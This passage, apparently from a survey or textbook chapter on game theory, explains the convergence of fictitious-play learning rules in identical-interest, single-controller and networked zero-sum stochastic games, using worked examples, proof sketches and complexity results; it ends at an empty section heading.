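In each round of Baudin and Laraki's rule, the players move their estimate u(s) for every state toward the payoff of their average actions π̂ in the auxiliary stage game:

f(s) = r(s, π̂) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π̂) u(s′).

The payoff steps βₙ again come from weights that never increase, and the steps must sum to infinity. Baudin and Laraki prove that if all players follow the rule from the same starting estimates, their average actions converge with probability one to the set of stationary equilibria, no matter how the players break ties.

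The synchronous version converges in all identical-interest stochastic games. The asynchronous version, which describes actual play, also needs the game to be ergodic, meaning that play can be in any state after some fixed number of steps, whatever the players do.

The following game, with γ = 1/2, is not ergodic.

| State | Choices | Stage payoff to each player | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Heads or tails | 0 | C if the choices match, F if they differ |
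| C | A or B | 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, otherwise 0 | G |
| F | None | 1.1 | G |

Suppose that in C player 1 has played A 10 percent of the time and player 2 has played it 60 percent of the time. These averages give a stage payoff of 2 × 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.48, so both players prefer F to C. If player 1 has always played heads in G and player 2 has always played tails, they keep doing so. Play never returns to C, so the beliefs about C never change. This is not an equilibrium, because player 1 could match player 2 in G and then play A in C, which gives an expected payoff of 1.2 there instead of the 1.1 from F.

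The synchronous version would keep revising the beliefs about C, and beliefs of 0.6 and 0.1 lead to A. The asynchronous version would also reach an equilibrium if play moved to a random state with a small probability after every step, because the game would then be ergodic.

Even in an ergodic game, the players may reach a bad equilibrium, and low beliefs in one state can change what they do in another. If both beliefs about C start below 1/3 in the game above, C becomes worth less than F, so the players have a reason to avoid C. Starting from G, they then get about 0.73 in total, compared with 1.33 if they went to C and played A.

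### Best replies raise the common payoff

The proof is easiest to follow in continuous time. Beliefs move toward best replies at a constant rate, and the payoff estimates follow

u̇(s) = κ (f(s) − u(s)),

where κ is again the speed of the payoff estimates relative to beliefs. It may be constant or fall over time, as long as its integral is infinite. Let gⁱ(s) be what player i could gain in the auxiliary game at s by switching from the average action to a best reply. Then

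df(s)/dt = Σ gⁱ(s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π) u̇(s′),

where the first sum runs over players and the second over next states. The first sum is the effect of the changing beliefs. It is never negative, because a change that benefits one player benefits all of them equally.

The second sum can be negative while the players are correcting estimates that were too high. Let H be the smallest value of f(s) − u(s) in any state. No estimate changes at a rate below κH, so f(s) changes at a rate of at least γκH in every state. In the state with the smallest gap, u changes at exactly the rate κH. Therefore

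dH/dt ≥ γκH − κH = −(1 − γ)κH.

Once H is zero or positive, it stays that way, and no estimate falls after that. If H is negative, it rises toward zero, and any estimate's remaining decreases add up to at most |H| / (1 − γ).

This bound is exact in the one-state coordination game when both players are already certain of B. With γ = 1/2, the correct estimate is 2. If the players start from an estimate of 10, then f = 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 and H = −4. The estimate can then fall by at most 8, which is how far it falls in going from 10 to 2.

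The estimates are bounded and the amount by which they can still fall tends to zero, so they converge. f(s) converges for the same reason, and it must have the same limit as u(s), since otherwise u(s) would keep moving in one direction forever.

The limit is an equilibrium because the gains gⁱ(s) tend to zero. They do so because they change gradually and, since f(s) is bounded, have a finite total over time. In the limit, no player can gain from a different action in any auxiliary game, and the estimates used in those games are the payoffs that the strategies produce. A player who cannot gain by deviating for one step cannot gain by deviating for longer, so the strategies form a stationary equilibrium. The payoff estimates converge to a single value for each state, even if the beliefs keep moving among several equilibria with that value.

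Even when these estimates converge, the players may not earn what they expect. In the earlier coordination game, where the players never choose the same action, the shared estimate would approach the value of receiving 1/2 in every round, although they receive nothing. The rule computes expected payoffs from the known model and the average actions, and never compares them with the payoffs the players have received.

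### What simultaneous moves cost

When all players move at once in discrete rounds, two changes that would each raise the shared payoff on their own can lower it together. Suppose a coordination game pays 2 if both players choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and that player 1 has played A 30 percent of the time and player 2 has played it 40 percent of the time. If both keep mixing at these rates, the expected payoff is 0.66. Player 1's best reply is A, which would raise the payoff to 0.8 if player 2 kept mixing. Player 2's best reply is B, which would raise it to 0.7 if player 1 kept mixing. If both switch at once, their actions don't match and the payoff is 0.

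| Belief step | Only player 1's average changes | Only player 2's average changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.730 | 0.680 | 0.540 |
| 0.1 | 0.674 | 0.664 | 0.670 |

The common payoff falls with the large step and rises with the small one because the gains are proportional to the step size, while the loss from the players moving together is proportional to its square. On the cth visit to a state, the belief step is 1/c, so the loss is at most a constant times 1/c², and the sum of these losses over all visits is finite.

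The smallest gap now satisfies

Hₙ₊₁ ≥ (1 − (1 − γ)βₙ) Hₙ − eₙ,

where eₙ is the loss in round n. By the same calculation as in continuous time, a loss of eₙ can lower any estimate by at most eₙ / (1 − γ) over all later rounds. The total of all future falls therefore tends to zero, and the estimates converge.

In their appendix, Baudin and Laraki instead argue from a rate, stating that H is never below a negative number of order n^(−(1−γ)/2). This bound holds for equal weights, but not for every sequence of weights the theorem allows. With weights of 1/(n + 1), the error in the one-state example above shrinks only like 1/(ln n)^(1−γ). The theorem still holds because its proof needs only a finite total.

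None of this requires play to visit every state. In the game with states G, C and F, the estimates also converge, but not to the values of an equilibrium. Ergodicity is needed to show that the gains vanish. For each state, the sum of the gains over all visits, with the cth visit weighted by 1/c, is finite. If a gain kept returning to some level ε, it would stay near ε for a fixed proportion of the following visits each time, because beliefs change slowly. Each return would add at least a fixed amount to the sum, making it infinite. The gains therefore tend to zero in every state that play keeps visiting.

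### Why one speed is enough

In zero-sum games, the payoff estimates must be updated more slowly than the beliefs, because f(s) is close to the minimax value only when the beliefs are close to equilibrium. The proof for identical interests does not require f(s) to be close to any particular value. Increases in the estimates raise the payoffs in all the auxiliary games, and the players' best replies raise them further. The relative speed of these two changes does not matter because both raise the payoffs.

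*(Smooth) Fictitious Play for Stochastic Games* (Baudin, Laraki and colleagues, 2023) presents a version that updates its payoff estimates in steps of κ/(n + 1), for any positive constant κ, so the estimates may move faster than the beliefs. This version still converges to the set of stationary equilibria in ergodic identical-interest games, but in zero-sum games it comes only within a constant times κ of equilibrium.

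Equal speeds can shrink errors in the payoff estimate much faster. In the earlier one-state game with γ = 1/2, if both players always choose B, equal weights leave about 0.06 percent of an initial error after a million rounds, while weights of 1/(n + 1) leave about 14 percent.

Convergence depends more on which estimates the players update than on how fast they update them. Baudin and colleagues also consider a fully asynchronous version, in which players update the payoff estimate only for the current state. They state that it converges in identical-interest games if γ is below 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states.

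A condition such as γ|S| < 1 can arise when the players update the estimate for only one state at a time. Suppose that u(s) exceeds f(s) by h in the current state. Lowering u(s) by βh reduces this excess by βh. It also lowers the auxiliary payoffs by at most γβh in each state from which play can reach s, while the players' estimates for the other states stay unchanged. The total excess over all states therefore changes by at most −βh(1 − γ|S|), which is negative if γ|S| is below 1. When the players update all the estimates together, they correct the excess in every state, and the condition is unnecessary.

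### Different starting estimates

So far the players have started from the same payoff estimates. If they do not, they will initially disagree about which states are worth reaching, and the auxiliary games will not be identical-interest games. Baudin and Laraki prove that the rule still converges to the set of stationary equilibria, and they prove it for the slightly larger class of team games. In a team game the stage payoffs differ only by a constant for each player:

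rⁱ(s, a) = r(s, a) + cⁱ.

The constant has to be the same in every state, because a bonus that one player received only in some states would give that player a separate reason to steer play toward those states.

A player who receives c more than player 1 at every step should have estimates c/(1 − γ) higher than player 1's. Let D(s) be how far the actual difference between their estimates for state s is from c/(1 − γ). Under this rule, D(s) changes in the same way as the disagreement between two players' estimates in a zero-sum game. Both players evaluate the same average actions, so their updates add no new disagreement, and discounting shrinks any initial disagreement.

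While D(s) is nonzero, one player's best reply can lower the payoff that another player expects. At equal speeds, the largest |D(s)| shrinks at least as fast as a constant times n^(−(1−γ)), and beliefs move by about 1/n in round n, so the loss in that round is at most of order n^(−(2−γ)). These losses also have a finite sum, so the argument for discrete rounds still holds.

Baudin and Laraki's own proof uses the continuous-time process. In the long run, the discrete process stays close to a set of points that a continuous path could keep returning to if given arbitrarily small disturbances. Since the largest |D(s)| falls along every path until it reaches zero, such a set contains only points with no disagreement, where the players effectively share one estimate and the identical-interest argument applies.

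### Estimates from each player's own best reply

Under the rule of Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar, each player forms a private estimate based on the best reply to their own beliefs. Such a rule would be attractive here because players could use it without knowing what kind of game they are in. Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2022), in *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller*, ask whether one rule with private estimates can converge in both zero-sum and identical-interest stochastic games, as ordinary fictitious play does when there is only one state.

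The difficulty mentioned earlier is that players with different beliefs expect different payoffs from their best replies. In state C of the three-state game, player 1 believes that player 2 plays A with probability 0.6 and expects a stage payoff of 1.2 from playing A. Player 2 believes that player 1 plays A with probability 0.1 and expects 0.9 from playing B. State F gives both players 1.1, so player 1 prefers C and player 2 prefers F.

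Once these values have entered the Q-estimates for G, player 1 wants to match there because it estimates that matching is better by 0.05, while player 2 wants to differ because it estimates that matching is worse by 0.10. The players receive the same payoff in every state, but at G they behave as if they were playing matching pennies. If they had used the current average, both would have valued C at 0.48 and agreed to avoid it.

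This breaks the step that the convergence proof depends on. When player 2 moves toward a best reply, player 2's expected payoff rises, but player 1's may fall. At G, if player 2 switches from matching to differing, this lowers player 1's expected payoff by 0.05, by player 1's estimates. Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar isolate this effect on the other player's payoff in their proof and point out that it can be negative whenever the players' Q-functions differ.

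Discounting does not remove the disagreement in the way it removes different starting estimates, because the players keep adding to it. Even when their Q-estimates for a state agree, their continuation payoffs differ by

v̂¹(s) − v̂²(s) = g¹(s) − g²(s).

In C this is 0.72 − 0.42 = 0.30. The new disagreement would disappear if both gains tended to zero, but the proof that they do assumes that the players already agree. Harris's function avoids this circularity in zero-sum games because it controls the sum of the two gains even while the estimates disagree.

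The example shows why the proof fails, but it doesn't show that the rule fails to converge. If the players keep visiting C, they can settle on A there, and both then expect the same payoff from C. Baudin and Laraki list convergence of this kind of rule in identical-interest and team games as an open problem and give no game in which it fails.

There are two partial answers. Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar prove convergence when a single player controls the transitions (see the next section). *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) covers identical-interest games in which any number of players influence the transitions. Each player keeps a private estimate, but computes it from their own average strategy instead of a best reply. The players' estimates then differ only because of errors in learning what each action is worth,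 and the paper proves that these errors fade quickly enough for convergence.

The result requires every state to be reachable from every other in one step, whatever the players do. The players must also keep choosing a random action with some probability ε, so they reach only an approximate equilibrium. In the long run, no player can gain more than

2ε / (1 − γ)² × (largest absolute expected stage payoff)

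by deviating. Donmez and colleagues tested the rule on games with three players, three states and three actions per player, with γ = 0.8, ε = 0.002 and payoffs between 0 and 1. The bound is then at most 0.1, and the largest possible gain fell below it within ten million steps.

One part of the proof seems to need a repair. The stated rate at which the disagreement between players' estimates falls is 1/k after k steps, but the recursion used gives a rate no better than k^(−(1−γ)). The argument still appears to work if the strategy step is (k + 1)^(−ρ) with ρ above γ. The simulations use ρ = 0.95, which meets this condition.

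Neither result settles whether private best-reply estimates converge in identical-interest games where several players influence the transitions. The question appears to be still open as of late 2026.

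## Games in which one player controls each transition

In the previous section's three-state game, private estimates cause trouble because the players disagree about whether state C is better than state F, and both influence which one comes next. Now suppose that player 1 alone decides which one comes next. In G, each player chooses heads or tails, and both receive 0.2 if the choices match. Play then moves to C if player 1 chose heads and to F if tails. C and F work as before and lead back to G whatever the players do.

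The players still disagree about C, where player 1 expects 1.2 and player 2 expects 0.9, but both expect 1.1 from F. With γ = 1/2, the auxiliary stage game at G has the following payoffs, with player 1's listed first. These payoffs exclude the value of returning to G, which is the same after either state.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 0.80, 0.65 | 0.60, 0.45 |
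| Player 1: tails | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.75, 0.75 |

Player 2 would prefer player 1 to choose tails, but this preference does not affect player 2's choice. In each row, player 2 gains 0.2 by matching, and would gain the same amount if it had player 1's payoffs. The players therefore choose as if they had a common payoff, although their estimates differ.

### Who controls the transitions

In a single-controller game, one player i controls the transitions in every state, so that

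p(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, aⁱ).

The other players' actions can still affect everyone's stage payoffs. For example, an inspector who travels between factories decides which site to visit next, while the managers decide only whether to follow the rules.

The controller can also vary from state to state. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* calls these switching-controller games, while Sayin's work, discussed below, uses the term "turn-based controllers".

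According to that 2023 paper, earlier work on either kind of control covered only zero-sum and potential games. All players act in every state, but only one player's action affects the next state, and that player can differ from state to state. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, use "turn-based" more narrowly, for games in which only one player's action in each state affects the rewards or the next state.

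The following game, with γ = 1/2, has a different controller in each state. It also combines opposed and common interests.

| State | Stage payoffs | Controller | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ | Player 1 | Y after heads, X after tails |
| Y | Both players receive 1 for each player who chooses heads | Player 2 | Y after heads, X after tails |

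### Why the other players' continuation payoffs do not matter

Suppose that player i controls state s. Another player j has the auxiliary payoff

Qʲ(s, a) = rʲ(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, aⁱ) vʲ(s′).

The last term depends on the controller's action aⁱ but not on player j's action, so it cancels when player j compares two actions. Replacing it with any other function of aⁱ therefore leaves player j's best replies unchanged.

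Two games are strategically equivalent if each player's payoffs in one are a positive multiple of that player's payoffs in the other, plus a term that does not depend on the player's own action. Strategically equivalent games have the same best replies to every belief, so fictitious play proceeds the same way in both. If all players have the same stage payoffs at s, replacing the other players' continuation terms with the controller's produces a strategically equivalent common-payoff game. If there are two players and their stage payoffs sum to zero, replacing the other player's continuation term with the negative of the controller's produces a strategically equivalent zero-sum game.

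In X, for example, suppose that both players value Y at 2 and X at 0 from the next step on. Heads by player 1 then adds 1 to both players' payoffs:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Player 1: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in the first row sum to 2, so the game is not zero-sum. Subtracting 2 from player 2's payoffs in that row makes the game zero-sum, and player 2 still gains 2 by choosing tails against heads.

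In equilibrium, player 1 chooses heads with probability 1/2, as in ordinary matching pennies, even though heads leads to the better state. Player 1's probabilities must make player 2 indifferent between heads and tails, and player 2's choice affects only the stage payoffs. Only player 2 departs from the matching pennies probabilities, choosing heads with probability 1/4. In the earlier two-state game, where both players influenced the transitions, both departed from them.

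Filar's *Ordered field property for stochastic games* proved that if one player controls the transitions in each state of a zero-sum game, and all payoffs, transition probabilities and the discount factor are rational, then the values are rational too. The controller may vary by state. Roughly, once we know which actions the players use, we can find the controller's probabilities by solving linear equations in the stage payoffs alone, and then find the values by solving linear equations too. If both players influence the transitions from a state, the values can be irrational. For example, suppose that player 1 receives 1 if both players choose their first action or both choose their second, and 0 otherwise, that play continues only if both choose their first, and that γ = 1/2. The value v then satisfies v² + 3v − 2 = 0, so it is (√17 − 3)/2, or about 0.56.

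### One controller and a common payoff

Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar use strategic equivalence to prove convergence with private best-reply estimates. Their rule is a synchronous version of the one that Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar proposed for zero-sum games. The theorem allows any finite number of players and makes these assumptions:

- All players have the same stage payoff function r, and one player controls the transitions in every state.
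- Every player knows r and p, and sees what the others choose for every state.
- The players use the same step sizes and start with the same beliefs and Q-estimates, such as even probabilities and zeros.
- The step sizes αₖ and βₖ lie between 0 and 1 and tend to zero, Σ αₖ and Σ βₖ are infinite, and Σ αₖ² is finite.
- βₖ is never larger than αₖ, and βₖ/αₖ tends to zero.

Under these conditions, all players' Q-estimates converge to the Q-function of a stationary equilibrium, and their beliefs approach equilibrium. As with Baudin and Laraki's synchronous rule, play does not need to visit every state, but the process is more like an algorithm than a description of how players behave.

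The same rule also converges in two-player zero-sum games. Neither kind of game needs all the step-size conditions. The zero-sum proof does not require Σ αₖ² to be finite, and αₖ and βₖ can be equal in games with identical interests.

### How the proof works

If a player j starts with Q-estimates of zero, every later estimate has the form

Q̂ʲ(s, a) = c r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, aⁱ) Vʲ(s′).

Here c is the same for all players and tends to 1, and Vʲ(s′) is a weighted sum of player j's past continuation payoffs for s′. The difference between two players' estimates therefore depends only on the controller's action. When another player moves toward a best reply, the controller's expected payoff rises by the same amount as that player's own. If several players controlled the transition, one player's move toward a best reply could lower another's expected payoff.

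It is therefore enough to follow the controller's estimates. Let f(s) be the controller's expected payoff in the auxiliary game at s when everyone uses their average action, and let gʲ(s) be player j's possible gain from a best reply. Let Hₖ be the smallest value, over all states and action profiles, of

r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, aⁱ) f(s′) − Q̂ⁱ(s, a).

The controller's Q-estimates can fall in round k only if Hₖ is negative, and then by at most βₖ|Hₖ|.

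As the beliefs move toward best replies, f(s) rises by αₖ times the sum of all players' gains, apart from a loss of order αₖ² because the players move simultaneously. The controller's Q-estimates also rise, since their targets assume that the controller will use a best reply. The controller's gain enters this second change with weight βₖ. Because βₖ is at most αₖ, it raises f at least as fast as it raises the targets for the Q-estimates above those based on f. The result is

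Hₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − (1 − γ)βₖ) Hₖ − Cαₖ²

for some constant C. Baudin and Laraki's proof for shared estimates leads to the same kind of inequality.

The estimates need not rise in every round, even late in the process, and showing that Hₖ tends to zero would not rule out a large total fall. For example, if Hₖ were −1/ln k and βₖ were 1/k, the possible falls would sum to infinity. Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar instead apply the inequality repeatedly and sum the results over many rounds. As in the proof for shared estimates, a loss of Cαₖ² in one round can lower any estimate by at most Cαₖ²/(1 − γ) over all later rounds. Since Σ αₖ² is finite, the total possible fall after round k tends to zero as k grows, and the estimates converge.

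The auxiliary games are now nearly fixed, and each is strategically equivalent to a common-payoff game. The results of Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin imply that the beliefs in each state approach a connected set of equilibria that all give the controller the same payoff. Every player's gain from a best reply therefore tends to zero.

Having one player control each transition avoids the circularity described in the previous section, because the gains vanish even while the players disagree. Once the gains have vanished, best replies add no new disagreement, and discounting removes any that remains.

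### Ties, starting values and unequal payoffs

The proof shows that beliefs converge to a connected set of equilibria, but not that they settle on a single one. One version of the paper guarantees convergence to a single equilibrium only if the limiting auxiliary games have finitely or countably many equilibria. The version in the conference proceedings omits this condition, but its proof has the same limitation. As in zero-sum games, an odd tie-breaking rule could keep the beliefs moving within the connected set forever.

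The proof also relies on equal starting estimates. Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar remark that the effect of different starting estimates disappears fast enough, but this depends on the step sizes. With βₖ = 1/(k + 2), a fraction 1/(k + 1) of the initial difference remains after k rounds, and the resulting losses have a finite sum. If βₖ is about 1/(k ln k), the remaining fraction shrinks only about as fast as 1/ln k. If αₖ is also about k^(−0.6), which the theorem allows, the bound on the total loss is infinite, and the proof would need another argument.

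A corollary allows the players' stage payoffs to differ, provided that when any player other than the controller changes action, that player's stage payoff and the controller's change by the same amount. For example, a player could receive a bonus in some states. Unlike in team games, the bonus can differ between states, because a player with no influence on the transitions cannot steer play toward states with larger bonuses.

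### When the controller changes from state to state

If different players control different states, the proof cannot use any single player's estimates in the same way. In a state that player 2 controls, player 2 may move play toward a state that player 1 considers worse, lowering player 1's expected payoff. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games* (Sayin, 2022) avoids this problem by having the players learn finite games of increasing length.

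The players divide time into epochs of 1 step, 2 steps, 3 steps and so on. Within each epoch, they act as if the game ended with the epoch's last step. They keep separate beliefs and Q-estimates for each state and each number of steps remaining, and carry them over to the next epoch. For example, a player in state X with three steps remaining uses what happened in earlier epochs in that state with three steps remaining. The players use smoothed best replies, which means they choose at random but favor actions with higher expected payoffs.

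Learning proceeds backward from the end:

1. With one step remaining, the payoffs in each state are just the stage payoffs, which never change. If these are zero-sum or identical, the beliefs converge by the known results for stochastic fictitious play in repeated games.
2. The values for the last step therefore converge, and so do the auxiliary payoffs with two steps remaining.
3. Only one player controls each state, so each limiting auxiliary game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum or common-payoff game. The beliefs with two steps remaining also converge, and the same argument applies with three steps remaining, and so on.

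Some states can have zero-sum stage payoffs while others have common payoffs, because the argument applies to each state separately. The zero-sum case requires two players, but the common-payoff case allows any number.

The players can also have different discount factors. Their total payoffs then normally don't sum to zero, even if all stage payoffs do. If player 1 wins 1 from player 2 in each of two steps, and their discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, player 1's total is 1.9 and player 2's is −1.5. But a player's discount factor affects only the continuation term, which has no influence on that player's choices in states the other player controls.

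The theorem requires that some sequence of actions can take play from any state to any other. Smoothing gives every action a positive probability, so play keeps returning to every state. The increasing length of the epochs also matters, because if play alternated between two states and every epoch had two steps, the last step would always fall in the same state. The players would then never learn what to do in the other state at the end of an epoch. The step sizes for beliefs must have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, and those for payoff estimates must tend to zero and have an infinite sum. Payoff estimates do not have to change more slowly than beliefs, because the values for later steps in an epoch settle first.

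### What the players learn in the finite games

For each number of steps remaining, the beliefs converge to a smoothed equilibrium of the corresponding finite game. In such an equilibrium, each player's mixed action maximizes expected payoff plus a small bonus for randomness. With almost no smoothing, the game with states X and Y gives approximately these results:

| Steps remaining | Value of X to each player | Value of Y to each player | Player 2's probability of heads in X |
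|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 3 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 3.5 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 1.094 | 3.75 | 0.172 |
| 5 | 1.211 | 3.875 | 0.168 |

As the number of steps grows, player 2's probability approaches 1/6, its value in the stationary equilibrium of the infinite game. Player 1 chooses heads in X half the time throughout.

The theorem does not guarantee that the strategies approach a stationary equilibrium in this way. For example, suppose that in some state each player chooses heads or tails, both receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise, and their choices do not affect the next state. With little smoothing, chance could lead them to settle on heads with three steps remaining and on tails with four. With enough smoothing, the only equilibrium has both players mixing evenly, so they match only half the time. Sayin notes that the convergence results for common-payoff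 games rely on sufficient smoothing.

The players ignore payoffs after the end of an epoch, which matters less and less as the epochs get longer. With γ = 0.8 and stage payoffs between −1 and 1, the payoffs that a player ignores with 30 steps left in the epoch are worth at most about 0.006. After 1,000 epochs, or 500,500 steps, only about 6 percent of all steps have had 30 or fewer steps left. However, the players need more and more memory and have to agree on when each epoch begins. Sayin suggests limiting the length of the epochs to save memory, though this causes a lasting approximation error. He leaves open what happens if players choose different lengths.

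### General payoffs

The original abstract of April 2022 claimed convergence for any stage payoffs with which stochastic fictitious play converges in a repeated game. The revised version covers only zero-sum and identical stage payoffs. A variant of Shapley's 3×3 game shows why the wider condition is not enough. Adding 2 to all of player 1's payoffs in row 1 makes that row best whatever player 2 does, so fictitious play converges in the stage game. Suppose, however, that rows 2 and 3 lead to a state that pays player 1 a further 4, row 1 leads to a state that pays nothing, and play returns from both to the original state. With a discount factor of γ = 1/2, the 4 is worth 2 when player 1 chooses a row, so all three rows have gained 2. The auxiliary game is then strategically equivalent to Shapley's original game, in which beliefs cycle, even if the players smooth their best replies, provided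 they do so only slightly.

Control by one player therefore does not guarantee convergence when payoffs are general. The counterexample of Schoenmakers and colleagues, which has two states and gives each player two actions in each, also has a single controller, but it concerns average payoffs and best replies to whole strategies.

Farina and colleagues show that even with a single controller, a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker goal than a Nash equilibrium, can be hard to find. In such an equilibrium, a mediator recommends actions to the players, possibly in a correlated way, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. Linear programming finds one efficiently in a one-state game. For games with several states, Farina and colleagues prove that if recommendations depend only on the current state, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete,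 which means that it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game. Complexity theorists generally expect such problems to have no efficient algorithm. The result holds for two players with two actions each, a single controller and any fixed discount factor from 1/16 up to 1, provided that the players must have almost nothing to gain by deviating, whatever the starting state.

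Every stationary equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium of this kind. A learning rule that quickly reached a stationary equilibrium in every single-controller game would therefore solve the hard problem efficiently. The result does not rule out a rule that always converges, but slowly.

The problem is hard because the recommendations must depend only on the current state. If the mediator can instead draw a whole stationary strategy for each player at the start, players in a single-controller game can learn a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently. Only the controller's strategy affects how often play visits each state, so the controller can choose these frequencies directly, and each player's payoff is then linear in their own choices. But the initial draw links the players' actions across states and across visits to the same state, which is impossible when recommendations depend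 only on the current state.

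## Networks, teams and potential games

The zero-sum results so far concern two players. With three or more, requiring payoffs to sum to zero restricts the players' incentives very little. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2024) point out in *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games* that any game becomes zero-sum after adding a player who has only one action and receives the negative of the other players' total payoff. In Shapley's 3×3 game, this dummy player would lose 1 in each of the six cells of the cycle and nothing in the other three. The original players would choose as before, and their beliefs would still cycle.

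A zero total is more useful when payoffs are also separable. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a two-player game against every neighbor on a network, uses the same action in all of them and adds up the results:

rⁱ(a) = Σ rⁱʲ(aⁱ, aʲ),

where the sum runs over player i's neighbors j. A polymatrix game is zero-sum if all the players' payoffs together sum to zero. The payoffs within a single pair need not.

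A dummy player in such a game can receive only a function of player 1's action plus a function of player 2's action, so the other two players' total must have the form F(a¹) + G(a²). Subtracting G(a²) from player 1's payoff and F(a¹) from player 2's leaves their best replies unchanged and makes the game between them zero-sum. Adding a dummy therefore works only for two-player games that already have the same best replies as a zero-sum game. The total in Shapley's game does not have the required form, because moving from column 1 to column 2 lowers it by 1 in row 1 but leaves it unchanged in row 2.

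The argument based on Harris's function V also works when payoffs are separable, with V now summed over all players. Each neighbor's movement toward a best reply changes a separate term in player i's payoff, so the effects add up and dV/dt = −V, as with two players. If player i's payoff depended on a combination of two opponents' actions, the effects of their movements would not simply add up.

### Transitions that keep payoffs separable

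Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023) extend these games to several states in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*. They require the stage payoffs in every state to form a zero-sum polymatrix game. The auxiliary payoffs must also remain sums of pairwise terms whatever the continuation payoffs are, because players' estimates of them can take many values during learning.

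This is a strong restriction on the transitions, which enter every player's auxiliary payoffs. If the next state depended on a combination of player 1's and player 2's actions, so would player 3's auxiliary payoff, which would then not be a sum of pairwise terms. Park and colleagues show that with more than two players, any influence on the transitions must take the form

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ wʲ(s) pʲ(s′ | s, aʲ).

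Transitions behave as if player j were picked at random with probability wʲ(s) and only that player's action affected the next state. Games with one controller per state are the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

A player with a positive weight influences everyone's continuation payoffs, so that player must be linked to everyone in the network of auxiliary games. This network can have more links than the stage payoffs require. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, each user of a computer system chooses an address, and a group of attackers, acting as one player, chooses several addresses to attack. The stage payoffs link each user only to the attackers. But after each round, security improves at the address of a randomly selected user, so the users influence the transitions and are also linked to each other in the auxiliary games.

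### Why a star works

Park and colleagues prove that fictitious play converges when the network of auxiliary games is a star, where the only links are between a central player and each of the others. In a star with at least three players, only the central player, player 1, can influence the transitions. The inspector who travels between factories would be at the center of a star if all the inspector's gains came from the managers.

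When an outer player changes action, only the payoffs on that player's link to the center can change, and all players' payoffs still sum to zero. The outer player's best reply is therefore the action that lowers player 1's payoff the most. The outer players' effects on player 1 are separate and add up, so if each chooses a best reply independently, together they minimize player 1's payoff. In effect, player 1 faces a single opponent in a zero-sum game. Player 1's equilibrium continuation payoffs therefore satisfy Shapley's equations, which have exactly one solution.

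The rule is essentially the one used by Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar, with private estimates based on best replies. Player 1 keeps a payoff estimate for each link and divides the continuation payoff equally among the links. Park and colleagues state that, under the two-player theorem's conditions on step sizes and visits to states, beliefs converge with probability one to a stationary equilibrium and the Q-estimates converge to its payoffs.

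As in the two-player case, ties can prevent convergence to a single equilibrium, and here they can also affect payoffs. Suppose player 1 always receives 1, paid by player 2 if player 1 chooses A and by player 3 if player 1 chooses B. Player 1's value is the same in every equilibrium, but the outer players' values are not. Player 1 could keep switching between A and B, each time waiting until everyone's estimates had adjusted, so the outer players' estimates would never settle. These swings cannot disturb play elsewhere, because the outer players do not influence the transitions.

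### Why other networks are hard

For other networks, Park and colleagues prove a hardness result about stationary coarse correlated equilibria, the mediated equilibria described in the previous section. Mediation makes little difference in these games. If n players have such an equilibrium in which nobody can gain more than ε by deviating, each player can keep the same action probabilities in every state but randomize independently of the others. This gives a Nash equilibrium in which nobody can gain more than ε(n + 1)/(1 − γ).

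With γ = 1/2, finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for some fixed ε > 0 if the network contains a triangle or a path through four players. Every connected network without either is a star. The proof starts from the fact that finding a stationary equilibrium of this kind is already PPAD-hard in two-player games with general payoffs where the players take turns, so that only one has a choice in each state.

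Adding a dummy player then makes these games zero-sum. When player 1 has the choice, the stage payoffs are r¹(a¹) and r²(a¹). Player 1 pays player 2 r²(a¹), and the dummy pays player 1 r¹(a¹) + r²(a¹). Players 1 and 2 receive the same payoffs as before, but every payment is now a transfer between two players. When player 2 has the choice, the dummy pays player 2 in the same way. Separability does not restrict the dummy's payments here, because the sum of the payoffs in each state depends on only one player's action.

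The three players form a triangle. If players 1 and 2 each have a separate dummy, the payments run along a path through four players. But only the stage payoffs follow this path, because players 1 and 2 both influence the transitions and are therefore linked to everyone in the auxiliary games. If the auxiliary games also formed such a path, nobody could influence the transitions, and an equilibrium would be easy to find by solving each state's polymatrix game separately.

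The convergence proof for stars also fails in other networks. Even with a single state, a player's payoff can differ between equilibria of a zero-sum polymatrix game. If that player influences transitions in other states, the differences affect what happens there, and a state then has no single value for estimates to converge to. However, Park and colleagues point out that a contraction is sufficient for fictitious play to converge but may not be necessary, and they leave other networks for future work. The hardness result makes fast convergence in all of them unlikely but does not rule out slow convergence.

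The difficulty also depends on strategies being stationary. If strategies may change over time, players can choose a distant final step and work backward from it, solving a one-state zero-sum polymatrix game for every state at each step. Park and colleagues show that the number of iterations this takes grows only polynomially with the number of players, states and steps.

### Teams that learn to coordinate

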